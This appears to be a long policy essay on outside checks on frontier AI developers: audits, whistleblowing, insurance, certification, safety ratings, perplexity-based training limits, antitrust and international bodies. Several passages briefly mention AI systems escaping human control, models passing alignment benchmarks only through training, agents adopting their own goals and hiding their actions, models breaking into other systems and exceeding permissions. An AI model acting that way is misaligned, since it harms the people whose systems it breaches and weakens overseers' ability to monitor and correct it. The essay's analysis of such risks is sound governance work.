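Developers have good reason to worry about leaks through outsiders. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents at METR itself. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. In May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information but regards both incidents as near misses.

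Anthropic reduces this risk by keeping the embedded team on company equipment and withholding the design of the models, which rarely matters for judging danger. Companies already show confidential material to financial auditors, prospective buyers and the specialists they hire to attack their systems. They can therefore protect secrets by handling them carefully, without refusing all outside review. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full version of a report to the board, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a summary. Anthropic's directors could then ask about evidence that its managers had redacted.

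The cost objection is weaker at this scale. The eleven-week assessment took METR about half a year of one person's work. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, received 110 pages of extra material for one review, and Anthropic answered more than 70 further questions from it over two months, according to 春夏冬. That is a real burden on the staff who know the answers, but a tiny one for a company that has just raised $93.5 billion. The burden would be greater for a small developer, which is one reason to ask for less than AAL-2 from companies behind the frontier.

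Qualified evaluators are harder to find than funding. METR has about 35 employees, according to Gyges, who doubts that so few people could even record what Anthropic is doing. They could not follow everything, but auditors normally take samples and concentrate on what could do the most harm. Still, if every frontier developer wanted an embedded team of six and METR supplied them all, it would soon have no staff left for other work.

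The hardest objection is that an audit may reassure people more than it should. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks verification and auditing are valuable aims but worries that they are premature, because there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control, and companies don't make standard claims about this that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. Good scores on an alignment benchmark may mean only that training has taught the model to pass it. Cotra therefore wants the evidence itself made public, so that other researchers can argue about it, instead of a verdict that rests on private judgment.

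This counts against certificates more than against reviews like METR's. In its May review, METR specified what was wrong with Anthropic's argument, and in its October review it warned that Anthropic's methods might miss a high risk. Neither review required a settled science of AI risk. The November assessment, however, is the kind of case that worries Cotra, because outside researchers can dispute METR's benchmark analysis but not the redacted evidence that also shaped METR's conclusion.

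The uncertainty can also disappear as a finding spreads. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), a summary of an Associated Press story, said Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. It did not mention that the estimate covered well-specified tasks, or that METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 times. Printing an assurance level beside a conclusion would at least remind readers how much the auditors had taken on trust, but it would help only those who knew what the levels meant.

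## Employees who object, resign or report

Employees are at a developer all year, while outside evaluators usually have a few weeks and see only what the developer agrees to show them. The engineers who run a safety test know how rushed it was and which results their managers left out of the report. Employees are also hard to replace, because few people can train a frontier model and competitors want to hire those who can.

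A threat to resign together can be very powerful, but staff don't always use it to make a company more careful. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees used it to defeat the board that was supposed to supervise their chief executive.

### Leaving and speaking up

The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), described two ways people respond to an organisation that is getting worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Managers listen more carefully to a researcher who could resign, so the option of exit can strengthen voice. But the people who care most about quality, who are also the most likely to complain, often leave first. If a developer's most worried safety researchers resign, they lose their access to evidence, and the colleagues who remain may be more comfortable with the risks.

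Employees of AI companies can lose money by resigning, because part of their pay is equity that "vests", or becomes theirs, in stages over several years. Someone who resigns normally keeps the vested shares and gives up the rest. At a private company, even vested shares are hard to sell until the company arranges a sale.

Suppose a researcher has $2 million in vested shares that she hasn't been able to sell, and another $1 million in shares that will vest over the next two years. If she resigns, she loses the unvested shares. She could also lose them if she complains and her managers dismiss her for it. Even after leaving, she has a reason to keep quiet, because a scandal would reduce the value of the shares she still holds.

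### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI made departing employees choose between their equity and their freedom to criticise the company. The exit papers contained a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. Even acknowledging the agreement violated it, according to the passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. People who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, according to another passage that Willison quotes.

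Altman apologised the next day. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that it dated from 2019 and that the company had noticed it about a month earlier.

On 22 May Vox published documents that made these statements harder to accept, as Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* also reported. In April 2023 Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that handled employees' equity. Several passages allowed that company to cancel former employees' shares or block their sale. Altman's signature shows that he formally approved those passages, though not that he had read them. Kwon had signed a separation letter stating that departing employees had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested equity.

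Vox also reported that OpenAI had pressured former employees, in two cases by giving them seven days to sign. When another refused and sought legal advice, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his equity and instead warned him that he could be shut out of future share sales. Shares he couldn't sell might be worth little to him, even though Altman could truthfully say that the company had never taken back vested shares.

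The table applies the old terms to the researcher with $2 million in vested shares and $1 million unvested.

| Her choice | Equity at risk under OpenAI's old terms | Equity at risk without them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay and keep quiet | None | None |
| Resign and sign the agreement | $1 million | $1 million |
| Resign and refuse to sign | $3 million | $1 million |
| Object from inside, and lose her job for it | Up to $3 million | $1 million |

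The last row reflects a clause that let the company reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion". Under the old terms, criticizing the company could cost a person up to $2 million, but leaving quietly carried no extra cost. In Hirschman's terms, people could avoid that loss on exit only by giving up their voice.

OpenAI reversed the policy on 23 May. NBC Los Angeles reported that the company told former employees in writing that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It also removed non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and released former employees from existing ones, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". That exception probably mattered most for senior staff who had negotiated their own agreements. The announcement did not promise that critics could join future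 share sales.

According to Kwon, the equity provision had existed for about five years. Throughout that time, a nonprofit board with a duty to the public oversaw OpenAI. The company dropped the provision within a week of the first press report. This is one of the clearest cases of insiders changing a frontier developer's conduct, and they had to give documents to a journalist to do it.

### A right to warn

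Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI that spring because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He refused to sign the exit agreement so he could criticise the company, and expected to lose his equity, according to Quartz. The reversal a few weeks later let him keep it.

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton and 11 other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that developers know far more about the risks than they have to disclose, and that staff are among the few people who can hold them to account. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the dangers that worried the signers were legal. The letter asked companies to accept four principles:

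- They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish critics through their vested equity.
- They would let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
- They would let staff discuss risks in public, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
- They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

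Eleven of the 13 signers had worked at OpenAI. All four who still worked there signed anonymously.

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted how few specific allegations came with the letter. Kokotajlo's only specific allegation in the accompanying press coverage was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. The signers may have had little to reveal, or their confidentiality agreements may have kept them from saying more. Outsiders couldn't tell which, and that supports the letter's argument even if the signers knew of nothing worse.

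Developers have since accepted parts of the first two principles. Anthropic publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Reporting Culture and Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025). OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy that October. Developers have made less progress on the fourth principle. OpenAI (2026) still forbids current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures.

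Since January 2026, California has required some developers to provide anonymous reporting channels, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* gives 2 August 2026 as the date when EU whistleblower protection extends to reports of AI Act violations.

### What a reporting channel needs

Suppose an engineer discovers that her manager kept repeating a failed safety test until the model passed. She needs someone to report this to who doesn't answer to that manager. She also needs protection from dismissal and from less obvious punishments, such as losing interesting work. If the chief executive supports the manager, she needs a way to report to the board, and if the board does nothing, she needs someone outside the company to report to.

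The table compares the two most detailed policies that frontier developers had published by January 2026. It draws on OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) and *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies.

| | OpenAI, January 2026 | Anthropic, December 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
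| Covers | Misconduct and any good-faith concern about AI safety | Suspected breaches of Anthropic's safety policy |
| Who handles a safety report | The Compliance team, with subject experts | The Responsible Scaling Officer |
| If the report concerns a leader | No separate procedure | Reports about the officer go to the company's president |
| Anonymous reports | Yes | Yes |
| Checks on the channel itself | None described | Monitoring, with internal and external reviews |

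Neither channel is clearly independent. Anthropic's officer is responsible for carrying out the safety policy, so a report that the company has broken the policy may well concern the officer's own work. Both the officer and the president are co-founders. OpenAI's Compliance team is further from the people who build models, but the policy doesn't explain how the team is independent of the company's executives.

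OpenAI also treats safety concerns differently from misconduct, which includes a breach of a safety policy only if the breach is intentional. It promises to investigate misconduct, acknowledge a report within two business days and normally give an update within 30 days. It lists failure to follow its Preparedness Framework as an example of a safety concern, and states that its review of such concerns is not a formal investigation. The review covers whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If the engineer complained that a model's safeguards were too weak, Compliance could close the case after establishing that senior leaders knew about the problem and had accepted it.

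Compliance may pass a concern to the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, but employees have no stated right to take a concern to the committee themselves or to appeal. They can go to a government authority without telling OpenAI first. The policy gives them no general right to consult an independent safety organisation or the press, though according to its European appendix, EU law may protect public disclosure in limited cases, such as an imminent danger to the public.

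AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the company's earlier three-page policy on raising concerns. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged that the new version at least partly addressed eight of them and called it the most comprehensive policy from any frontier developer. But AIWI found that the policy did not commit OpenAI to several things that California requires, including monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly reports to directors. OpenAI may do these things without saying so in the policy.

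Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published full policies by then. The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), which predates both documents in the table, gave Google 4.9 out of 10, OpenAI 4.8, Anthropic 4.7, Meta 2.2, xAI 1.0 and DeepSeek 0.

A good policy may still fail to protect anyone. AIWI cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays rewards for reports of financial wrongdoing. About 75% of the people it rewarded had first reported inside their company, and people who had done so made up 95% of its documented retaliation cases. If both figures applied to the same 100 whistleblowers and 20 of them suffered retaliation, the rates would be:

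- Reported internally first: 19 of 75, or about 25%
- Went straight to the regulator: 1 of 25, or 4%

The figures come from different groups, so the real gap could be much smaller or larger. But it makes sense that internal reports are riskier, because an employer can't punish a complaint it doesn't know about. Some AI employees expect reprisals for reporting internally. One respondent to AIWI's survey, quoted in *AI Companies: Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies*, said that official channels would probably bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". No major AI developer regularly publishes the number of reports, their outcomes and how many reporters later left, which would help staff judge whether a channel is safe.

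### Letters and a resignation in 2026

Staff can also object publicly as a group. On 28 July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller developers published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signers on the first day. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported more than 1,200 a day later.

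Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter. OpenAI endorsed it as a company, saying in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. The letter is good evidence of what people in the industry believe, but weaker evidence that staff will restrain their employers, because the signers asked the government to act and didn't require any company to give up anything.

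In another letter in 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their employers to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Both companies were reportedly negotiating for the kind of arrangement that Anthropic had refused.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a public post, which MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) dates to September 8. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". In his view, OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were racing because they trusted competitors even less.

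Two researchers who lead teams at Anthropic publicly backed his account of the danger, Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Two years earlier, OpenAI's current employees had not dared to put their names to a much milder letter. But in the remarks Nolan quotes, neither researcher accused Anthropic of acting irresponsibly. Such an accusation would have been a harder test of how much criticism the company tolerates.

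Public attention to AI risk surged in the days after Coxon's post, according to *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), and calls from chief executives for a slowdown added to it. The post probably contributed, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had recently broken into other organisations' systems, which would have worried people anyway. There is no public evidence that either company changed a safety rule or delayed a model because he resigned. OpenAI announced Paul Christiano's appointment to its foundation's board the day after the post, but two attorneys general had already required it to find a director of that kind.

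The July letter's effect is also uncertain. Nolan describes the training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic that summer as partly a response to rising concern among staff. OpenAI attributed its own pause to the break-in at Hugging Face and the growing abilities of its next model.

### Money, secrets and replaceable staff

Employees who hold shares profit from the growth they are supposed to question. If a delayed release cut the share price by 10%, someone with $3 million in shares would lose $300,000. Silence from staff is therefore poor evidence that a company is safe. Criticism from them is more credible, because they usually have something to lose by it. A stock market listing may help a little, because once any initial restrictions end, former employees can sell their shares without waiting for the company to arrange a sale.

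Companies also worry that staff will leak secrets out of spite or to help a competitor. The Right to Warn signers agreed that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should first use an adequate internal process if one exists. But a bad motive doesn't make a report false, and OpenAI's policy sensibly protects anyone who reasonably believes what they report, whatever they think of their manager. AIWI runs a service that lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information, so employees can find out whether a worry is justified before deciding to report it.

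Some companies have taken the argument for secrecy too far. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets, though Anthropic endorsed California's law in September 2025. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that when AIWI campaigned for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, one of them sent it a cease-and-desist letter. A policy explaining how to report a problem should not contain trade secrets.

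Automation is a more serious threat to employees' power. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). People still direct and review that work, so they have not become easy to replace. But if AI agents can eventually keep a project going without most of its engineers, a mass resignation like the one OpenAI's staff threatened in 2023 would do much less damage.

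Fewer people would also know what was happening. Suppose each person who sees a dangerous shortcut has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does is:

- With 100 witnesses: 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%
- With 10 witnesses: 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Real colleagues influence one another, so the true figures would differ. Each of the ten might also be harder to replace than any of the original hundred. But a company that wanted to hide the shortcut would need to keep only ten people quiet.

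## Insurers, customers, ratings and industry agreements

Employees, insurers, customers and competitors have no vote in how an AI developer is run, but they can all influence it. Employees can withhold their work, insurers can refuse cover, and customers can take their business elsewhere. A bad public rating can put off both insurers and customers. Competitors can agree to slow down together, which would remove the main reason developers give for not slowing down alone.

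### How insurance can make companies safer

An insurer charges a fixed premium and pays for certain losses if they happen. Suppose 1,000 companies use AI systems, and each has a 1% chance of causing $10 million of harm in a year. The expected loss for each company is $100,000, so the insurer charges each a little more than that. If companies whose staff check the system's output turn out to cause half as much harm, the insurer can charge them about $50,000 less. A company that can do the checks for $30,000 then saves money by doing them, even if no law requires them. The insurer can also refuse to cover companies that don't do the checks, or exclude a risk that it can't price.

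*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives fire safety as an example. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and most American states and cities now adopt model codes that the association and a similar body write.

Insurance works as a form of governance only if insurers know enough about their customers. An insurer can inspect a warehouse, but it usually can't see which AI models a company runs or whether anyone checks what they produce. The companies with the riskiest systems may then be the keenest to buy cover (adverse selection), and a company may become careless once insured (moral hazard). In 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, assessed generative AI against nine standard criteria for an insurable risk. According to CSIS, generative AI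 failed three outright, including those on information and on the largest possible loss.

### Exclusions and specialist cover

Many existing business policies don't mention AI and therefore may cover it, but insurers are preparing to exclude it. Since January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes AI-related injury, property damage and harms such as defamation from a general liability policy (Insurance Journal, 2026). The definition quoted in Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* covers any machine-learning system that can create "content or responses", which includes almost everything frontier developers sell.

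The insurer W.R. Berkley has gone further by excluding any "actual or alleged use" of AI. A company could lose cover merely because someone suing it claimed that AI was involved.

CSIS reports that by April 2026, state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from their policies. But the insurer AIG says it has no current plans to use its exclusion. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that broad exclusions could make policies less attractive and that some insurers may charge extra for AI risks instead.

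A few specialist insurers already assess the AI risks they cover. Munich Re insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself, and Beazley's underwriters ask how a customer governs its AI before they offer cover. Insurance is supposed to reduce risk through such checks, but these policies pay out at most $25 million to $50 million per customer.

### Why insurers can't cover a catastrophe

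Frontier developers need far more than that. OpenAI reportedly had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks in October 2025. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and its insurance did not cover the full amount, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

Part of the difficulty is that AI losses may all come at once. If the accidents at the 1,000 companies in the example are unrelated, about ten happen each year, more than 20 would be very rare, and the insurer pays about $100 million a year. If instead all the companies use the same model, and the 1% is the chance of a flaw that affects them all, the insurer still pays $100 million a year on average. But it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other, so it would need about $10 billion in reserve to survive that year.

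A disaster that killed millions of people would be harder still to insure. Insurers have no past cases from which to estimate how often it would happen, and the damages would exceed what the developer and all its insurers could pay. The developer also has little reason to buy cover for damages far beyond its own assets, since it would go bankrupt anyway. Anthropic warns investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity.

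Governments have sometimes covered losses above a set amount for such a risk. The United States did so for nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wants compulsory liability insurance for AI companies, modeled on nuclear insurance. CSIS points out that the nuclear scheme covers roughly 100 reactors at known sites under a single regulator. There are even fewer frontier developers, but people use their models almost everywhere, so an insurer would find it much harder to predict what could go wrong.

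Insurers will therefore probably have more influence over a hospital that uses Claude than over Anthropic, which can pay for most ordinary losses itself. They may also influence Anthropic's directors. Berkley wrote its exclusion partly for the policies that pay directors' legal costs, and Anthropic has disclosed that its own insurance of this kind is getting more expensive. Directors who might have to pay their own legal costs in a suit like the one over Blue Bell's ice cream would probably read safety reports more closely, though some good candidates might refuse to serve.

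Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require the frontier developers they buy from to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. They also propose audits, which could give insurers some of the facts they lack.

### What customers can ask for

A bank choosing an AI supplier can't test a frontier model as METR does, so it may ask for a certificate instead. The main international standard for managing AI inside an organisation is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023 by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. (The Insurance Services Office also uses the initials ISO but has no connection with it.)

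A company that wants the certificate first decides which products and activities it will cover. It then has to adopt an AI policy, make people responsible for carrying it out, assess risks and effects on the public, choose controls, run internal audits and correct the problems it finds. An outside certifier checks the company's documents and whether staff follow them. The certificate lasts three years, and the certifier returns each year for a shorter check. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained one.

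The certificate is evidence that a company has a working procedure for finding and handling AI risks. It does not show that a model is safe, because the standard sets no limit on dangerous abilities and no pass mark for safety tests. A company that lets its model exceed its permissions in 5% of tasks could get a certificate if it records its reasons and reviews the figure every quarter, while a company that allows only 1% could fail because it keeps poor records. A certificate for a company's chatbot may also not cover an unreleased model that only staff use. The company chooses and pays its certifier, as the factories in Gujarat did under the old system.

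Contracts settle who pays when something goes wrong. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A clinic that pays $20,000 a year and loses a $2 million lawsuit over a model's bad advice could recover at most $20,000 from OpenAI. The main exception is intellectual property claims, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google promise to cover for their customers. These terms give developers a stronger reason to prevent copyright disputes than injuries, although victims can still sue a developer directly, as the plaintiffs in *Raine v. OpenAI* did.

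Large customers could in principle demand better terms, but CSIS finds that they often accept terms they would refuse from any other kind of supplier, because only a handful of companies sell frontier models. Some customers also want fewer restrictions. Google and OpenAI employees, for example, protested against military pressure to loosen them.

### The AI Safety Index

Customers who can't judge a developer themselves can look at a public rating. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff collected published documents and test results up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey to fill gaps. Seven experts then graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

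| Company | Overall grade, July 2026 | Score (A = 4.0) | Previous grade, December 2025 | Existential safety | Information sharing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F | D |
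| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | F | D- |

Every company did better at sharing information than at existential safety, which means preparing for AI that could threaten humanity's survival. The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have replaced it with anything durable.

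The overall grade depends on how much weight each area gets. If each letter grade is counted as the lowest score it covers, Anthropic's six grades average about 2.55 with equal weights, a C+. If existential safety made up half the total, the average would be about 2.05, a C. Someone worried mainly about extinction could reasonably prefer the second figure, while a bank worried about bad advice to customers would give existential safety much less weight. Within each area, each reviewer decided how much each indicator mattered. The institute keeps the reviewers' individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether they broadly agreed.

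Like the grading of the White House commitments, the index relies mostly on what companies disclose, so it can underrate a secretive company and overrate one that publishes a lot. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use. The scores also predate the break-in at Hugging Face and the training pauses that followed. The institute has campaigned for slower AI development since at least 2023, so companies can dismiss a bad grade as advocacy. The index's specific criticisms, such as its complaint that OpenAI's leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group, are more useful than its ranking of companies with similar scores.

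### The Frontier Model Forum

Competitors know more about one another's technology than customers do, and they can cooperate on safety. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum publishes guidance on testing and safeguards and has helped fund outside safety research. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. If one company discovers a way around its model's safeguards, the others can check whether their own models have the same flaw.

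The forum cannot order a member to delay a model, and its members fund it. Neither xAI nor DeepSeek was among the six companies. The forum is a good way to spread techniques that every member already wants, but it does not solve the commitment problem.

### Limits measured by perplexity

OpenAI's leaders made a much more ambitious proposal in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), suggested that developers agree on common limits based partly on perplexity. He wants them to promise not to cross the first limit until people can better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

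Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assign a probability to each possible next token. If *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then over a text of *n* tokens:

Loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

Perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives the correct token a probability of 1/4 every time has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

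OpenAI measures this loss on its own private code before the later stages of a model's training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that models began solving open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. Perplexity therefore fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki, quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

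On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits on how intelligent AI becomes, with safeguards in place before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The Rupture Brief notes that neither their essay nor Pachocki's includes outside checks.

A limit on loss has an advantage over a limit on computing power because a lower loss would reveal when a company has trained a better model on the same computers by improving its methods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee making this point and considers loss a good candidate for one measure among several.

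Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's own loss figures and offering to collaborate. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit, because it misses much of what makes models capable and companies could easily game it. It also ignores reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on an index of capabilities that Anthropic uses. If developers capped only the first stage of training, they would probably put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

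The companies' figures are not comparable either, because each tests its models on its own code. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 150. If one company splits the passage into 200 tokens and the other into 250, their average losses per token are 0.75 and 0.60. If companies had to stop when their average loss fell below 0.70, only the second would have to stop.

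Dividing the total by the number of characters would solve that problem. The companies would still need a common test text that none of them had trained on, and someone to check that they reported the results honestly. Kaplan suggests using evaluators who work inside the companies, though the evaluators would also have to watch for progress that loss doesn't measure.

### A safety measure or a cartel?

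American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell. If three carmakers agreed not to improve their engines for two years, customers would get worse cars and the companies would save money on research. An agreement between AI developers to limit capabilities has a similar form, whatever the reason for it. In 1978, a professional association argued before the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding by engineers protected public safety. The Court rejected the argument and held that companies can't defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

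Companies may, however, jointly ask the government for a law that restricts them all, and each may usually adopt a policy independently even if competitors do the same. Developers would therefore take less legal risk if each announced its own perplexity limit than if they signed a contract. But this would be a weaker commitment, because each could drop its limit at any time.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Public statements alone are weak evidence of an agreement, since executives can support the same policy without promising one another anything. A joint commitment to stop at Pachocki's limit would give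 such plaintiffs a much stronger case.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering talks about safety, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could clarify that companies may share a discovered flaw or a test method, but it probably could not protect them from private lawsuits over an agreement to stop improving their products.

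People who see the proposals as a safety measure can point out that a shared limit would let careful companies slow down without losing customers to careless ones. It would also bind the leaders first and give smaller developers time to catch up, so it would be a poor way to shut out rivals. Publishing loss figures also puts a company at a disadvantage, because it shows competitors how much progress the company has made.

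The cartel interpretation is more convincing when it concerns the leaders' own profits. If they all stopped at the same level, none would need to pay for a bigger training run to keep its customers. They could also set conditions for crossing a limit that exclude newcomers, such as safety work that only a company with hundreds of specialists could do. Makers of steel electrical conduit did something similar in 1980 at the fire association that insurers had founded. They packed its annual meeting with new members, who voted down a proposal to approve a competing plastic product. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that antitrust law applied to their actions.

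The proposals so far look more like an unfinished safety measure than a cartel, since nobody has agreed to a limit and the companies are still competing hard. The risk of a cartel would grow if the leading companies chose the limits in private, measured their own compliance and decided which newcomers had met the conditions. An independent body whose members have no stake in any developer could do all three jobs, under rules that smaller companies can afford to follow.

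## International bodies and how they are supervised

Developers in different countries could agree to limit AI only if they trusted whoever checked the agreement, and few governments would trust a rival's officials to do that. An international organisation might be more acceptable, but none does this yet. Existing bodies collect and assess information, but they can't inspect a company or stop a model.

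### What exists so far

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members summarise existing research in an annual report and shorter briefs. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) require the report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can describe a danger but not tell governments what to do about it. The panel's *FAQ* also rules out setting or enforcing standards.

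The panel published its first report in July 2026 and a brief on the break-in at Hugging Face on 21 September. According to the announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do. It produced the brief within about ten weeks of the break-in, while the UN's climate panel takes six or seven years over each round of reports. But Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, points out that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. The panel also has no right to see a company's records.

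The International AI Safety Report grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The British government commissioned it, according to its press release. The 2026 edition gives ultimate responsibility for the text to its chair, Yoshua Bengio. More than 30 countries and organisations nominated advisers, who commented on drafts but had no veto. The countries listed include China but not the United States.

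The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has run a reporting framework for AI companies since February 2025. Companies that choose to take part answer questions about how they follow a code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in 2023. The OECD publishes the answers but does not audit them.

| Body | Who chooses its leaders | What companies do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UN scientific panel | The 40 members elect two co-chairs | Employ some of the members |
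| International AI Safety Report | The British government appointed the chair | Comment on drafts |
| OECD reporting framework | The OECD's member states choose its secretary-general | Write the published answers |

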